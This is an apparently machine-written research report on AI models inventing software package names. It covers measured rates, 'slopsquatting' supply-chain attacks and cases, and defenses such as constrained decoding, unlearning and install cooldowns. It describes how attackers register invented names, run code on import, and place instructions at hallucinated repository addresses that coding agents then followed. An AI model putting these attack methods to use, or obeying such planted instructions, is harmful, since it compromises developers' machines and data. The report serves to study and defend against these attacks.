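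*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models, with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, on 270 requests that nobody could fulfill. Some asked for an impossible algorithm, and others for a package or feature that does not exist. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if the model wrote code for the nonexistent thing, even if it first warned that the thing might not exist.

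Larger models were much better at recognizing theoretically impossible requests, with the rate of hallucinated responses falling from 84% for models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those with at least 80 billion. For packages and features that sounded plausible but did not exist, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. Models can't deduce whether a package with a given name exists the way they can deduce that an algorithm is impossible.

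DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model, accepted all 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages that users named. In Churilov's test, which was closer to ordinary work because most tasks didn't name a nonexistent package, only 2.93% of the model's JavaScript package mentions were inventions.

The choice of prompt explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for the choice of model. Models caught 86% of misspelled names of real packages, but they wrote code for correctly spelled fictional packages 94% of the time. Presenting a task as routine work instead of asking a question raised the hallucination rate by 21 percentage points.

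Hallucination rates depend so much on the prompts that no single set of prompts can give a general rate. Some researchers search for prompts that make models invent more package names. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes a tool for this, HFuzzer, which found more distinct invented Python packages than an earlier method did.

### Do models know that the names are wrong?

Models can often identify an invented package name when asked. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mix of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek identified more than 75% of their own invented names as invalid. CodeLlama called most names valid, whether real or invented.

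The models therefore seem to have some relevant information that they don't use when they first name a package. That information may not include whether a particular package exists. Real packages appear in a model's training data and invented ones mostly don't, so a model could do well just by judging which names are familiar.

Further training can also change the rate a great deal. Krishna and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B and two versions of it that Nvidia and Abacus.AI had trained further. In Python, 25.9% of the original model's answers had an invented import, compared with 4.8% for Nvidia's version and 2.4% for Abacus.AI's. In JavaScript, the rate was 24.4% for the original and 0.2% for Nvidia's version, but still 20.4% for Abacus.AI's. The companies probably didn't teach their models the contents of a whole registry. Their versions may have learned to choose better-known packages,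 or to rely more on the standard library, which leaves fewer chances to invent a package.

Gaps in knowledge still matter. All 16 models in the 2024 study did worse on Python tasks about packages and topics that had been popular in the previous year, which their training data would have covered less. Models that named a wider variety of packages also tended to have higher hallucination rates.

### How much does writing the import first contribute?

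Having to name a package before writing the code that uses it could lead a model to name a library that would be convenient but does not exist. The studies show that models also invent names when they don't have to name packages first, but they don't show how much this requirement increases the rate.

In Djire and colleagues' main experiment, models received a task and replied with only a list of packages. On average, about a quarter of the Python names were invented. Llama 3.1 8B invented 24.5% of the packages in its Python lists. In Krishna and colleagues' test, where the same model wrote code, 5.5% of its Python answers had an invented import. The lists averaged about 11 packages each and the tasks were different, so the two figures don't show that writing code makes models invent fewer names. But they also give no evidence that models are more reliable when they only have to name packages.

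In the 2024 study, 13.8% of the Python packages that models named in install commands did not exist, compared with 16.2% of those they named in reply to the two questions. The rate was lower in install commands for 14 of the 16 models. The comparison is rough because the models could choose when to write an install command, and may have done so mostly for familiar packages.

A model can still get the name wrong when the code comes first, as the *Delulu* benchmark showed for imports. In the OpenTelemetry line above, Claude Haiku 4.5 had already written the correct class name when it got the package wrong. JavaScript puts the names to import before the package name, which gives a model slightly more context than Python's `from bs4 import BeautifulSoup`, where the module comes first. Nobody seems to have tested whether this helps.

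The order may matter more for how easily the mistake can be fixed. When Dasu and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3.2 to use a nonexistent npm package, it made up an install command, a basic example and configuration options. Once a model has built its code around an invented package, replacing the import isn't enough, because no real package has those functions. If the model had written the body first, using functions from a real library, someone could correct a wrong package name by changing one line.

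Spracklen and colleagues asked models for packages once with the finished code and once with only the task, but combined the results into a single rate. Reporting the two separately would show whether models invent fewer names when they see the code first. But the finished code included its own imports, and a model could have copied an invented name from them. A better test would remove the imports from the finished code, ask the model to restore them, and compare the invented names with those in the original header.

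## How are invented package names turned into attacks, and how often has this happened?

An attacker can register a package name that models tend to invent, put harmful code in the package and wait for someone to install it. Researchers who tried this with harmless packages got downloads, and someone published malware under at least one name after a model had invented it. But no public report seems to prove that a model's suggestion led a particular victim to install a malicious package.

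### Four conditions for an attack

Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. It works only if four conditions hold:

1. Models give the same invented name repeatedly.
2. The registry lets an outsider register that name.
3. Someone registers it and uploads harmful code.
4. A person or an agent installs the package.

An attacker can find recurring invented names by asking models ordinary programming questions and checking whether the packages they recommend exist. Churilov's experiment found 104 names that all five models invented, and he puts the model fees at about $1,160. A name doesn't have to come up often to be useful to an attacker. Suppose 10,000 people a month ask a question that produces the name 5% of the time, and one in ten of those who get it installs the package without checking. The attacker gets 50 installations a month from one free registration.

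Attackers can't register some invented names. On npm, only the Ember organization can publish packages whose names begin with `@ember/`. The .NET registry reserves prefixes such as Microsoft's. Go has no central registry, and Lanyado found in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that many invented Go packages pointed to accounts or web domains that already had owners. PyPI bans certain names, but its security team told Churilov that 41 Python names on an earlier version of his list of shared names could still be registered.

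npm also refuses names that are too similar to existing ones. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, argues that this offers no protection because invented names don't resemble real ones. Some do, though. Of the 16 JavaScript names that all five of Churilov's models invented, five are one character away from a registered package. The security company Socket still considered all five open to outsiders, so npm's rule doesn't reliably stop near misses either.

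A malicious package's code can run when the package is installed or when a program imports it. Many malicious packages use a script that the installer runs automatically. npm now asks for the developer's approval first, according to Clubic's *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (2026), and attackers have responded by putting the code where it runs on import, even if the program never uses what it imports.

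### Related attacks and the origin of the term

Typosquatting relies on human typing errors. In 2017, for example, an attacker published `crossenv` on npm to catch people who wanted `cross-env`.

Dependency confusion exploits the way installers choose between registries. A company might keep version 1.2.0 of an internal package on a private registry. If an attacker publishes version 99.0.0 of a package with the same name on npm, an installer that checks both registries may choose the attacker's package because its version number is higher. In 2021, the researcher Alex Birsan disclosed that he had used this method to get his code into more than 35 companies. Attackers still use it. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) describes packages numbered 100.100.100.

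In slopsquatting, the installer fetches exactly the package that the command names, and nobody has to mistype anything. Slopsquatting can overlap with attacks that use the names of companies' internal packages. Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package registries, says a model might suggest such a name, perhaps because its training data included leaked code. An attacker who had registered the name publicly could then reach that company's developers. Nesbitt had not seen this happen.

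The term "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025, when Nesbitt and Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation were discussing the logs that registries keep of requests for packages that don't exist. Anyone with access to these logs could see which invented names people try to install. Larson suggested the term, from "slop", slang for low-quality AI output, and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. Lanyado had already described the attack in 2023.

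### What the known cases prove

| Case | Had a model produced the name? | Who registered it? | Did anyone install it? | Was the code harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `huggingface-cli`, 2023–24 | Yes, repeatedly | A researcher | Thousands of downloads | No |
| `react-codeshift`, 2026 | Almost certainly | A researcher | One to four downloads a day | No |
| PhantomRaven, 2025–26 | Not shown | Someone who later described it as research | More than 86,000 downloads | It collected data about users and their machines |
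| One npm name in Churilov's data, 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, according to a malware record |

Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending `pip install huggingface-cli`. The `huggingface-cli` command is real, but it comes with the package `huggingface_hub`. He uploaded an empty package under the invented name and reported more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months. He published a second package under a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automatic scanners.

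The number of people misled by a model could be far smaller. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and says it is unclear whether generated code caused them. Someone who knew the command could have guessed the package name without a model's help. By February 2024, an Alibaba research project's installation instructions also named the package, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024). Some downloads may have come from people following those instructions, and automated systems can download the same package many times.

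The second case began in October 2025, when someone published 47 model-written skills, which are files of instructions for agents. At least two of them included instructions to run a package called `react-codeshift`, which did not exist. The name looks like a blend of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

Eriksen registered the name on January 14, 2026, to keep it from attackers (*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, 2026). By then, 237 GitHub repositories referred to it. That number overstates how widely the error had spread, because all the references came from the same source and most of the repositories were direct copies of the project. One user had put the file in more than 30 repositories.

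The package harmed nobody. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, mostly from scanners and registry mirrors, and then between one and four a day. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the skills. This is plausible, since downloads of an unused package normally drop to zero after the first day, but download counts don't show whether an agent or a person downloaded it.

### Did models suggest the PhantomRaven names?

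Koi Security's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies*, from October 2025, describes 126 malicious npm packages. The packages contained only a harmless program, but their dependency lists pointed to a file on the attacker's server. During installation, npm downloaded and ran that file, which collected email addresses, network details and information about the systems companies use to build software.

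Koi Security attributes the names to model hallucinations. One of its examples is `unused-imports`, which resembles the real package `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. An assistant might well suggest the shorter name, but the company doesn't show an example of a model doing so. It also says that some victims installed the packages on an AI's recommendation, but gives no evidence for this.

Many of the names have a simpler explanation. ESLint, a linter for JavaScript, lets people leave out the `eslint-plugin-` prefix in configuration files, so `unused-imports` appears in real projects as shorthand. A person or a model could mistake this shorthand for a package name. An attacker could also collect such names from public projects without using a model.

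Later findings fit this explanation. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026) identified 88 more packages from the campaign. Many are named after plugins for Babel, another JavaScript tool, but lack the plugins' usual prefix. Misal and Raj also call this slopsquatting, but they describe one group of names as a bet that developers would forget the prefix, which is a human error.

Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) lists another 83 packages and describes the campaign as imitating companies such as Adobe and Airbnb. One package had a version numbered 99.0.0, which is typical of dependency confusion.

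The campaign may not have been criminal. In March 2026, the packages' author told Misal and Raj's company, Endor Labs, that the aim had been to show organizations their weaknesses, possibly for a reward. The author also removed the code that collected data. Endor Labs had objected that the packages gave no sign of being research and came from constantly changing accounts, but it found no indication that the code had taken passwords or access keys.

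Someone could test Koi Security's explanation by asking models from mid-2025 ordinary questions and counting how often they recommended these names. None of the three companies' reports includes such a test. Durnas considers `unused-imports` a possible case of slopsquatting but acknowledges that nobody can prove what the attackers intended. The package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, though she notes that some could come from old documentation or other packages' dependencies. npm has since taken control of the name.

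### Weaker claims

OpenSourceMalware, a service that tracked a wave of malicious npm packages in August 2026, was unsure where the package names came from, according to a Clubic article whose headline attributes the wave to AI hallucinations. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* notes that many names contained one of two recurring strings. This looks more like automatic name generation than a list of common model errors.

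OpenSourceMalware has also presented a package with 168,000 downloads as an example of an attacker exploiting an invented name. Confirming this would require model answers from before the package was registered.

Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, recounts a near miss at the software company Softjourn. An agent recommended a malicious package, and an engineer noticed that its repository was only a few days old. This kind of case would show a model leading someone to malware, but Churchill doesn't name the package, so nobody else can check whether a model had invented the name before the attacker registered it.

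### How often does someone register an invented name?

Churilov's five models invented 2,282 package names in April 2026. When he checked in November, 25 of them (1.1%) had been registered. Two of those packages were empty, and one of the two was openly a name reservation. npm had removed a third because of malware. He did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

The removed package is the strongest evidence that someone has used an invented name for malware, because the model produced the name before anyone registered it. But the person who registered it may have chosen the name for another reason, or may have been a researcher. According to OpenSourceMalware, researchers seeking security rewards published 25% to 41% of the malicious packages that a major database recorded between October 2024 and January 2025.

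If models invent 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names they give, and someone registers 1.1% of those within six months, roughly one package mention in 2,000 refers to an invented name that someone registers in that time. The risk would be higher if attackers chose the names that models invent most often, and lower if most of the 25 packages are harmless.

The estimate leaves out names that an attacker had registered before the models produced them. Churilov's study counts such names as real packages, so the 25 cases would not include any that an attacker registered before April 2026.

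He did find at least 23 names that the models still suggested although packages with those names had previously hosted malware. npm had replaced 13 of these packages with harmless placeholders, which keep attackers from taking the names. PyPI had removed the other ten. The data don't show whether attackers chose these names because models suggested them, or whether models learned the names from the packages or from text about them.

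A developer can also install the wrong package when no attacker is involved. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of `tabula`, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The PyPI package with that name is an unrelated text formatter last updated in 2012, and the right one is `tabula-py`. Schipper cites a study in which half of the names a detector flagged as hallucinations already belonged to PyPI packages of this kind, low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

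### Does publishing invented names attract attackers?

Churilov was able to test this because he accidentally published the list of names that all five models invented. The list was online from April 30, 2026, until November 7. In that period, someone registered one of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 others (1.1%).

His main analysis compared 87 published names with 101 unpublished ones of similar length and frequency. None of these published names had been registered, compared with two of the unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.9 percentage points fewer registrations among published names to 2.5 points more.

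The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to about 10.5%, but would probably have missed a doubling. The archived copy of the list had only 20 downloads, so few people may have seen it. The result therefore doesn't show that publishing such names is safe.

### When an agent installs the package

A person typing an install command has a moment to notice an unfamiliar name. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, argue that this check has helped keep the risks of installing packages manageable. An agent can choose a package and install it within seconds, often without asking for approval.

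Researchers tested agents on projects whose setup instructions contained misleading package names and other traps. The agents nearly always caught obvious misspellings but sometimes installed packages with plausible alternative spellings. Names that models invent are usually plausible too, although the names in this test came from the instructions. Results also depended on the coding tool, since the same model could catch an attack in one tool and miss it in another.

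Agents will also install packages that humans have named by mistake. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers scanned documentation that companies publish for AI agents. They found 120 sites where the documentation referred to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and offered software that contacted them when installed. A system at a Fortune 500 company installed it within an hour, and dozens of other organizations followed. The article calls this slopsquatting, but it attributes the names to ordinary causes such as abandoned projects and copying errors.

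Someone who can tamper with an agent's instructions can also steer it toward a package of their choice. *Trust Me, Import This (2026)* examines this kind of attack.

The July 2026 news reports about "HalluSquatting" are based on *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Tel Aviv University, the Technion and Intuit. The study covered invented addresses for code repositories and invented names for skills, but not package names. A user who asks an agent to download a project often gives only its name, so the model has to supply the account that owns it. Models got the account wrong for 92% of recent popular projects.

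The researchers placed instructions for agents at some of these wrong addresses. Coding assistants fetched the material and followed the instructions in 20% to 65% of attempts, and general-purpose assistants that installed skills did so in 40% to 100%. Each setup had only 10 or 20 attempts, and the researchers chose projects and skills that models were likely to get wrong, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

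*Skills That Don't Exist (2026)* describes a similar test. The researchers published a harmless skill under a name that models had invented. An agent recommended it and, when told to install it, found and installed the researchers' version.

In Schipper's logs of ordinary work, his agents proposed 34 different packages in August 2026, and the only one missing from the registries was his own unpublished software. This sample is too small to show that agents have stopped inventing package names. If 5% of names were invented, independently of each other, a sample of 34 would still contain none about 17% of the time.

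### Is the danger large or mostly theoretical?

The case for concern is that the attack takes few resources, that one invented name can reach users of several companies' models, and that agents can install a package without a person checking it. Agents also write instructions for other agents, as with `react-codeshift`, so an error can persist after the model that made it is no longer in use. But many of the warnings come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and no published counts over time show whether attacks are increasing.

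Attackers can also compromise packages that people already use, which is more productive and doesn't require waiting for a model to make a mistake. In August 2026, someone took over the account of the maintainer of `keyv`, a JavaScript package. The resulting malware spread to more than 400 packages, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026), and `keyv` alone had more than 600 million downloads the month before.

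The lack of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that there are none, because malware records describe what a package does, not why someone installed it. To prove a case of slopsquatting, an investigator would need the model's answer as well as the malicious package, and victims may not have kept the answer. The available evidence suggests that slopsquatting is practical but that attackers either rarely use it or use it without anyone recognizing it. The registry logs that Nesbitt and Larson discussed could help clarify this by showing how often people and agents request invented names that nobody has registered yet.

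## Can invalid imports be prevented before or during generation?

Invalid imports can be prevented if the software that runs the model has a complete list of valid names, because it can then block every token that leads to any other name. When models wrote tests for existing projects, this eliminated invalid imports but raised the share of correct tests by at most 4 percentage points. The same technique stops models from inventing packages in install commands. Retrieval and further training make invented names rarer but don't rule them out. A name on the list can still belong to the wrong package or a malicious one, so some checks have to happen at installation.

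### Blocking tokens that lead to an invalid import

In constrained decoding, the software that runs a model sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero before picking the next token. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general procedure, in which a checking program adds each candidate token to the text so far, tests whether the result still satisfies the rules, and returns the allowed tokens to the software. This requires no change to the model or the prompt.

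*No More Import Errors* applies this to the imports in tests that models write for existing Java and Python projects. The basic version has four steps.

1. List the valid imports. A program scans the project, its installed packages and the standard library for every import statement that would work. Popular projects have around 100,000 of them, too many to put in a prompt.
2. Detect the start of an import. The constraint switches on when a line begins with `import` or, in Python, `from`, followed by a space. Because of the space, a variable called `importantVariable` doesn't trigger it.
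3. Mask the other tokens. The software allows only tokens that continue at least one statement on the list. It scales their probabilities up to a total of 100%, picks the likeliest, drops the statements that no longer match, and repeats this for the next token.
4. Release the constraint. At the end of the line, or at the semicolon in Java, the model can write freely again until the next import.

Suppose a model has written `import` and a space, and the probabilities for its next token are 50% for `linkreader`, 40% for `requests` and 10% for `csv`. If no module called `linkreader` is available, the mask removes that token, which raises `requests` to 80% and `csv` to 20%.

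In one case, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was writing a test for the web framework Django and had produced `from django.db.migrations import serialize`. The most likely next token, at 77%, was a line break, which would have ended the statement there. The test would then have failed, because that module contains nothing called `serialize`. The second most likely token was also invalid, so the software took the third. The third token's probability was at most 11.5%, since the second and third together had at most 23%. For the same bug, the full method described below produced `from django.db.migrations.serializer import serializer_factory`, which exists, and the finished test was correct.

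### Why models got stuck writing imports

With the basic version of the constraint, models often wrote one valid import after another until they ran out of space and never reached the body of the test, which the researchers call an import streak. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B on tests that reproduce a known bug and tests that check what a function currently does. In Java, the constraint prevented 93 import errors in total, but 44 of those cases ended in an import streak.

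One streak occurred when Llama was writing a test for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Without the constraint, its test imported NumPy, which isn't available to SymPy's tests. With the constraint, the model still began a line with `import`, but the software made it finish the line with a SymPy module. NumPy was still the most likely next import, so the model began another line with `import`, and the same thing happened again. The constraint starts only after the word `import`, so it doesn't make that word less likely. The model wrote a long run of unused imports, which it could not go back and delete.

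The researchers' solution is beam search, which keeps several possible continuations and compares their total probabilities. In the SymPy case, `import` had a probability of 97% and `from` had 3%. Beam search with two candidates extends both and multiplies the probabilities along each path. Suppose all the valid modules together had a probability of only 1% after `import`, because NumPy had nearly all the rest, and `sympy` had 90% after `from`. The path through `import` then has a total of at most 0.97 × 0.01, or about 1%, while `from sympy` has 0.03 × 0.9, or 2.7%, so beam search chooses `from sympy`. This works only with the model's original probabilities, because scaling the valid modules up to 100% first would make the path through `import` look likely again.

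The second addition is a lookup for imports that name a real class but give the wrong location. GPT-OSS-120B began its import of `ConsumeInitMode`, a class from the messaging system RocketMQ, with the wrong package, so the basic constraint forced it to import a different class from that package. With the lookup, the model writes its imports freely. When one is invalid, the software searches the list for the same class name elsewhere and corrects the location. It discards the line and starts constraining the model only if it finds no match. Wrong locations were also the most common import error in the LangChain programs described earlier, so a lookup might help there too.

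Together, beam search and the lookup reduced the 44 Java streaks to seven. Beam search accounted for most of the improvement. In the Java tests that reproduce bugs, it cut the number of streaks from 28 to seven, and adding the lookup cut it to three. Keeping four candidates instead of two did not help consistently.

### Valid imports and correct tests

The researchers used 103 Java bugs and 323 Python bugs, for a total of 1,704 tests across both models and both kinds of test. Without any checks, 206 tests had an import error. The table sums the paper's results across all of these settings.

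| Method | Import errors left | Correct tests |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 206 | 525 |
| Retrieval: add relevant valid imports to the prompt | 92 (45%) | 547 |
| Constrained decoding with beam search and lookup | 0 | 556 |
| Work out the imports from the finished test body | 20 (10%) | 534 |
| Show the model its error messages, up to three attempts | 89 (43%) | 564 |

On average, constrained decoding turned 14% of the import errors into correct tests. The share of correct tests rose by 1 to 4 percentage points in seven of the eight combinations of language, model and kind of test, and did not change in the eighth. Most of the other tests with corrected imports failed for different reasons, such as using a method that an object doesn't have. The last row of the table has an advantage because the model could try again. With two repair attempts after constrained decoding, the total was 583.

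The number of import errors left is a poor guide to the number of correct tests. Working out the imports afterward left fewer errors than retrieval (20 versus 92) but also added fewer correct tests (nine versus 22). One possible reason is that retrieval shows the model some of the project's real classes before it writes the body. Adding the right imports to a finished body can't fix code that misuses those classes. The differences are small, though, and the researchers don't claim they are statistically significant.

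Constrained decoding added an average of 16 to 21 seconds per test to generation times of about 2.5 to 3.5 minutes.

### Letting one model write the imports for another

The method needs control over the model's token probabilities, so it works only with open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines. To use it with GPT-5.2, the researchers had GPT-OSS-120B write the imports under the constraint and then gave them to GPT-5.2, which wrote the rest of the code.

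| Tests | GPT-5.2 writes everything | GPT-OSS-120B writes the imports |
|---|---|---|
| Java, reproduce a bug | 47 of 103 correct | 50 of 103 correct |
| Java, check a function | 56 of 103 | 57 of 103 |
| Python, reproduce a bug | 154 of 323 | 158 of 323 |
| Python, check a function | 198 of 323 | 201 of 323 |

The number of import errors fell from 40 to three. All three remaining errors occurred because GPT-5.2 added its own imports despite instructions to use only those provided. The combination produced 11 more correct tests out of 852, a gain of 1.3 percentage points.

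GPT-5.2 did slightly better when it wrote code to fit imports it had not chosen than when it chose the imports itself. Choosing the imports and writing the body therefore seem to be separable tasks, at least for tests, where the code being tested largely determines what to import. The experiment doesn't cover new programs, which leave more of that choice open.

### What a list of valid imports cannot do

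The constraint ensures that an import exists, not that the code needs it. It can't add a missing import, remove an unused one, or supply a necessary one to which the model gives zero probability.

Any gap in the list blocks a correct import. The Python scan can miss modules written in C and names that a module creates while it runs. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods* (2026) reports a similar problem with a constraint on library features, such as function parameters. The constraint reduced invented features on one benchmark and had mixed results on two others. Sometimes it led to fewer correct programs, because its list of valid names came from incomplete documentation.

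The list also includes only what is already installed, which makes sense for tests in an existing project. But a model writing the link script on a machine without `beautifulsoup4` could not import `bs4`, even though installing the package would take seconds.

### Constraining package names

For new programs, the registry can serve as the list of allowed package names. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built a constraint from the 706,618 package names then on PyPI. The constraint stays off while a model writes explanations or ordinary code and switches on after `pip install` in a code block.

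The software stores the names as an automaton, which works like a branching diagram. Each point stands for the letters written so far, and its branches lead to the letters that can come next in a real name. A token often contains several letters, so the software checks them one by one and blocks the token if any letter has no matching branch. It allows a space or line break only when the letters so far form a complete name. For example, a model asked how to install Protocol Buffers, a data format, might suggest `google-protobuf` because the code is imported as `google.protobuf`. `google-protobuf` is not on the list, so the model can't finish writing it as a package name.

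The researchers tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a program that searches for prompts likely to produce invented packages. Without the constraint, between 3.3% and 8.4% of the package names did not exist. With it, the rate was zero for all five models. The design almost guarantees this result, because the constraint and the evaluation both rely on PyPI's list of names.

Four models recommended roughly as many packages as before, but CodeLlama's total rose from 1,004 to 1,514. The constraint could have caused this increase, or the prompts could have differed between the two runs.

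Answers took 7% to 28% longer, a small delay of 0.06 to 0.58 seconds on average. Building the automaton takes about four seconds, but a saved copy loads in less than a tenth of a second. Scores on HumanEval did not change, as expected, since its problems don't call for install commands.

The experiment covers only names after `pip install`. The 2024 study of 16 models found that most answers contain no such command. Liu and colleagues did not test `requirements.txt` files or coding agents. A constraint on imports would also need a table that maps packages such as `beautifulsoup4` to their module names. The list also needs regular updates, or the constraint will block new packages.

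### Seven defenses compared on eight small models

Djire and colleagues used the package-recommendation tasks described earlier to test seven defenses that don't require a list of allowed tokens. The languages were Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust.

- Retrieval searches the registry and adds five packages to the prompt.
- Self-refinement has the model check and revise its own answer up to five times.
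- Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token.
- The other four methods change the choice of tokens in more complicated ways. Three of them compare the model's predictions with those of a smaller model or of its own earlier layers, and the fourth, called nudging, lets a second model supply a token when the first is uncertain.

Retrieval lowered the average hallucination rate the most, from 29.7% without a defense to 18.1%. According to the paper's abstract, retrieval reduced the rate in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but the detailed results show a reduction in 24. JavaScript was the main exception, where retrieval raised the rate for seven of the eight models and increased the average by 12.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect a problem with the search index or its settings. In the other languages, retrieval may have benefited because a model had written each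 task from the description of a popular package.

Greedy decoding and self-refinement both reduced the average rate to 25.6%. DoLa, which compares a model's layers, increased it to 38.0%, mostly because of very poor results with the two DeepSeek models.

A defense can also lower the hallucination rate by making the model recommend fewer packages, including useful ones. To check for this, the researchers measured how many recommended packages matched the package the task was based on or others with similar descriptions. On average, greedy decoding best balanced avoiding invented packages with recommending useful ones. The comparison doesn't appear to include retrieval, so it doesn't show that greedy decoding is better than retrieval. Results also varied by model. In Python, greedy decoding cut the hallucination rate from 35.1% to 14.9% for the smallest Qwen model but raised it from 35.6% to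 44.3% for the smallest DeepSeek model.

Methods that worked for recommending packages did not always work for writing code. In complete programs, self-refinement increased the number of invented packages as well as real ones. Some of the more complicated decoding methods also introduced syntax errors. With nudging, for example, 29% of one DeepSeek model's Rust programs had syntax errors.

The researchers then told the models to install and use packages that did not exist. The paper's abstract gives the maximum increase of 45 percentage points mentioned earlier, but in the detailed results that figure is closer to the average. Without a defense, the mean rate rose from 29.7% to about 73%, and in the worst case, Gemma 4B's JavaScript rate rose from 14.6% to 88.6%. Either retrieval or self-refinement had the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations, but the average with these defenses was still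 about 60%. Methods that only change how the software picks tokens add no information about which packages exist, and the fabricated name in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat it.

### Training models not to invent packages

Further training changes the model itself, so it also helps when nobody checks the output, but it can damage other abilities. In the 2024 study, training on answers without invented packages reduced DeepSeek-Coder's hallucination rate from 16.1% to 2.7%. Liu and colleagues report that the model's share of correct HumanEval solutions fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

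Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried a more targeted method called adaptive unlearning. The model answers programming prompts, and a program looks up every package name in a saved copy of PyPI's list. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the process continues.

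After training, the share of package names that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model invented fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, and its average score on coding tests rose slightly. For a 16-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the coding score dropped by 4.2 percentage points. The training used 20 prompts, and the 40 test prompts were reworded versions of the same 20, so the results don't show how well the method works on new tasks.

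Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, tested whether this kind of training carries over to other uses. They found the parts of a model that most affect its choice between real and invented names, and trained small additions to those parts. The hallucination rate fell, relative to its earlier level, by 65.4% when the models recommended packages for new prompts, 34.0% when they wrote install commands, and only 12.8% when they wrote code. A model that has learned to recommend real packages may therefore still import invented ones.

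### A valid name can be the wrong one

All methods that rely on a registry treat every name in it as correct. Suppose a model needs a package that extracts tables from PDF files and starts to write an invented name beginning with `tabula`. A constraint based on PyPI could make it stop there, because `tabula`, the old text formatter mentioned earlier, is a complete name on the list. The package would then install successfully, and the error would appear only when the program called a function that the package doesn't have. Without the constraint, the installation would have failed, revealing the mistake earlier.

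The same weakness helps attackers. Once someone registers an invented name, a constraint allows it and retrieval may recommend it. Adaptive unlearning would train the model to use it, since the registry lookup would count the name as real. The researchers call this oracle poisoning and recommend checking the saved list for such packages before training, which is hard for a registry with hundreds of thousands of packages. This is a practical concern, since the models that Churilov tested still suggested names that had hosted malware.

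A shorter list gives more protection. Liu and colleagues' constraint can use any list of names, such as a company's approved packages. The model could then suggest only reviewed packages, although the constraint could still push it toward one that doesn't fit the task.

### Controls at installation

Approved lists can also work without access to the model, by blocking the installation of packages that aren't on them. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, recommends that companies keep such a list. For other packages, it advises developers to check the download count, the maintainer's history and the creation date, and to be suspicious of packages less than 30 days old. It also recommends automatically blocking packages below a minimum age.

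Many installers now have a version of this age check, often called a cooldown, which ignores any release that has been public for less than a set time. The delay is meant to give other people time to discover malware. A post on Nesbitt's website, *package managers need to cool down* (2026), cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks on software packages. In eight of them, the attackers had less than a week to reach victims, so a seven-day delay would have protected most users.

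In the six months to February 2026, five JavaScript installers added a delay before installing newly published packages, and the main Python installers have one too. The delay is often optional, but some tools now apply it by default. The JavaScript installer pnpm waits one day unless the user changes the setting, according to its *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. According to *package manager trends* (2026), the update tool Dependabot began waiting three days by default in August. The feature was still under discussion for Go's tools and PHP's Composer. In those languages, an update tool can delay automatic updates, but a person or an agent can still install a package published ten minutes ago.

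A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so Dependabot and some other tools skip the delay when a new version fixes a known vulnerability. Many installers also let users exempt packages they trust.

Cooldowns probably protect less against slopsquatting than against the attacks they were designed for. When an attacker takes over a popular package, thousands of projects may install the new version within hours, so someone is likely to notice quickly. A package under an invented name may have only a few downloads a day, so its malware could remain undiscovered for longer than a week. The attacker can also wait, because models may keep suggesting the name for months. A cooldown works best against a name registered very recently, because the installer finds no version old enough to install and stops, which gives a person or an agent a reason to check the name.

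Linux distributions such as Fedora are stricter, because people review a package before users can install it through the system's own installer. A company can do something similar with an approved list. Neither an approved list nor a delay will catch a safe package that does the wrong job, like `tabula`. That mistake usually becomes apparent only when someone checks or runs the code.

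## What can linters and repair loops fix after the code is written?

A linter can find nearly all unused imports and delete most of them safely, because the evidence is usually in the file. Missing imports are harder to repair, since several modules may define the name that the code needs. In one test, a system that looked up documentation and had models revise their code cut library errors by 38% to 55%. Repair loops like this can also break working programs, and this system installs missing packages after checking only that they are on PyPI.

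### Finding and deleting unused imports

The short program below finds the unused imports in the link script, saved as `links.py`.

```python
import ast

tree = ast.parse(open("links.py").read())
imported, used = set(), set()
for node in ast.walk(tree):
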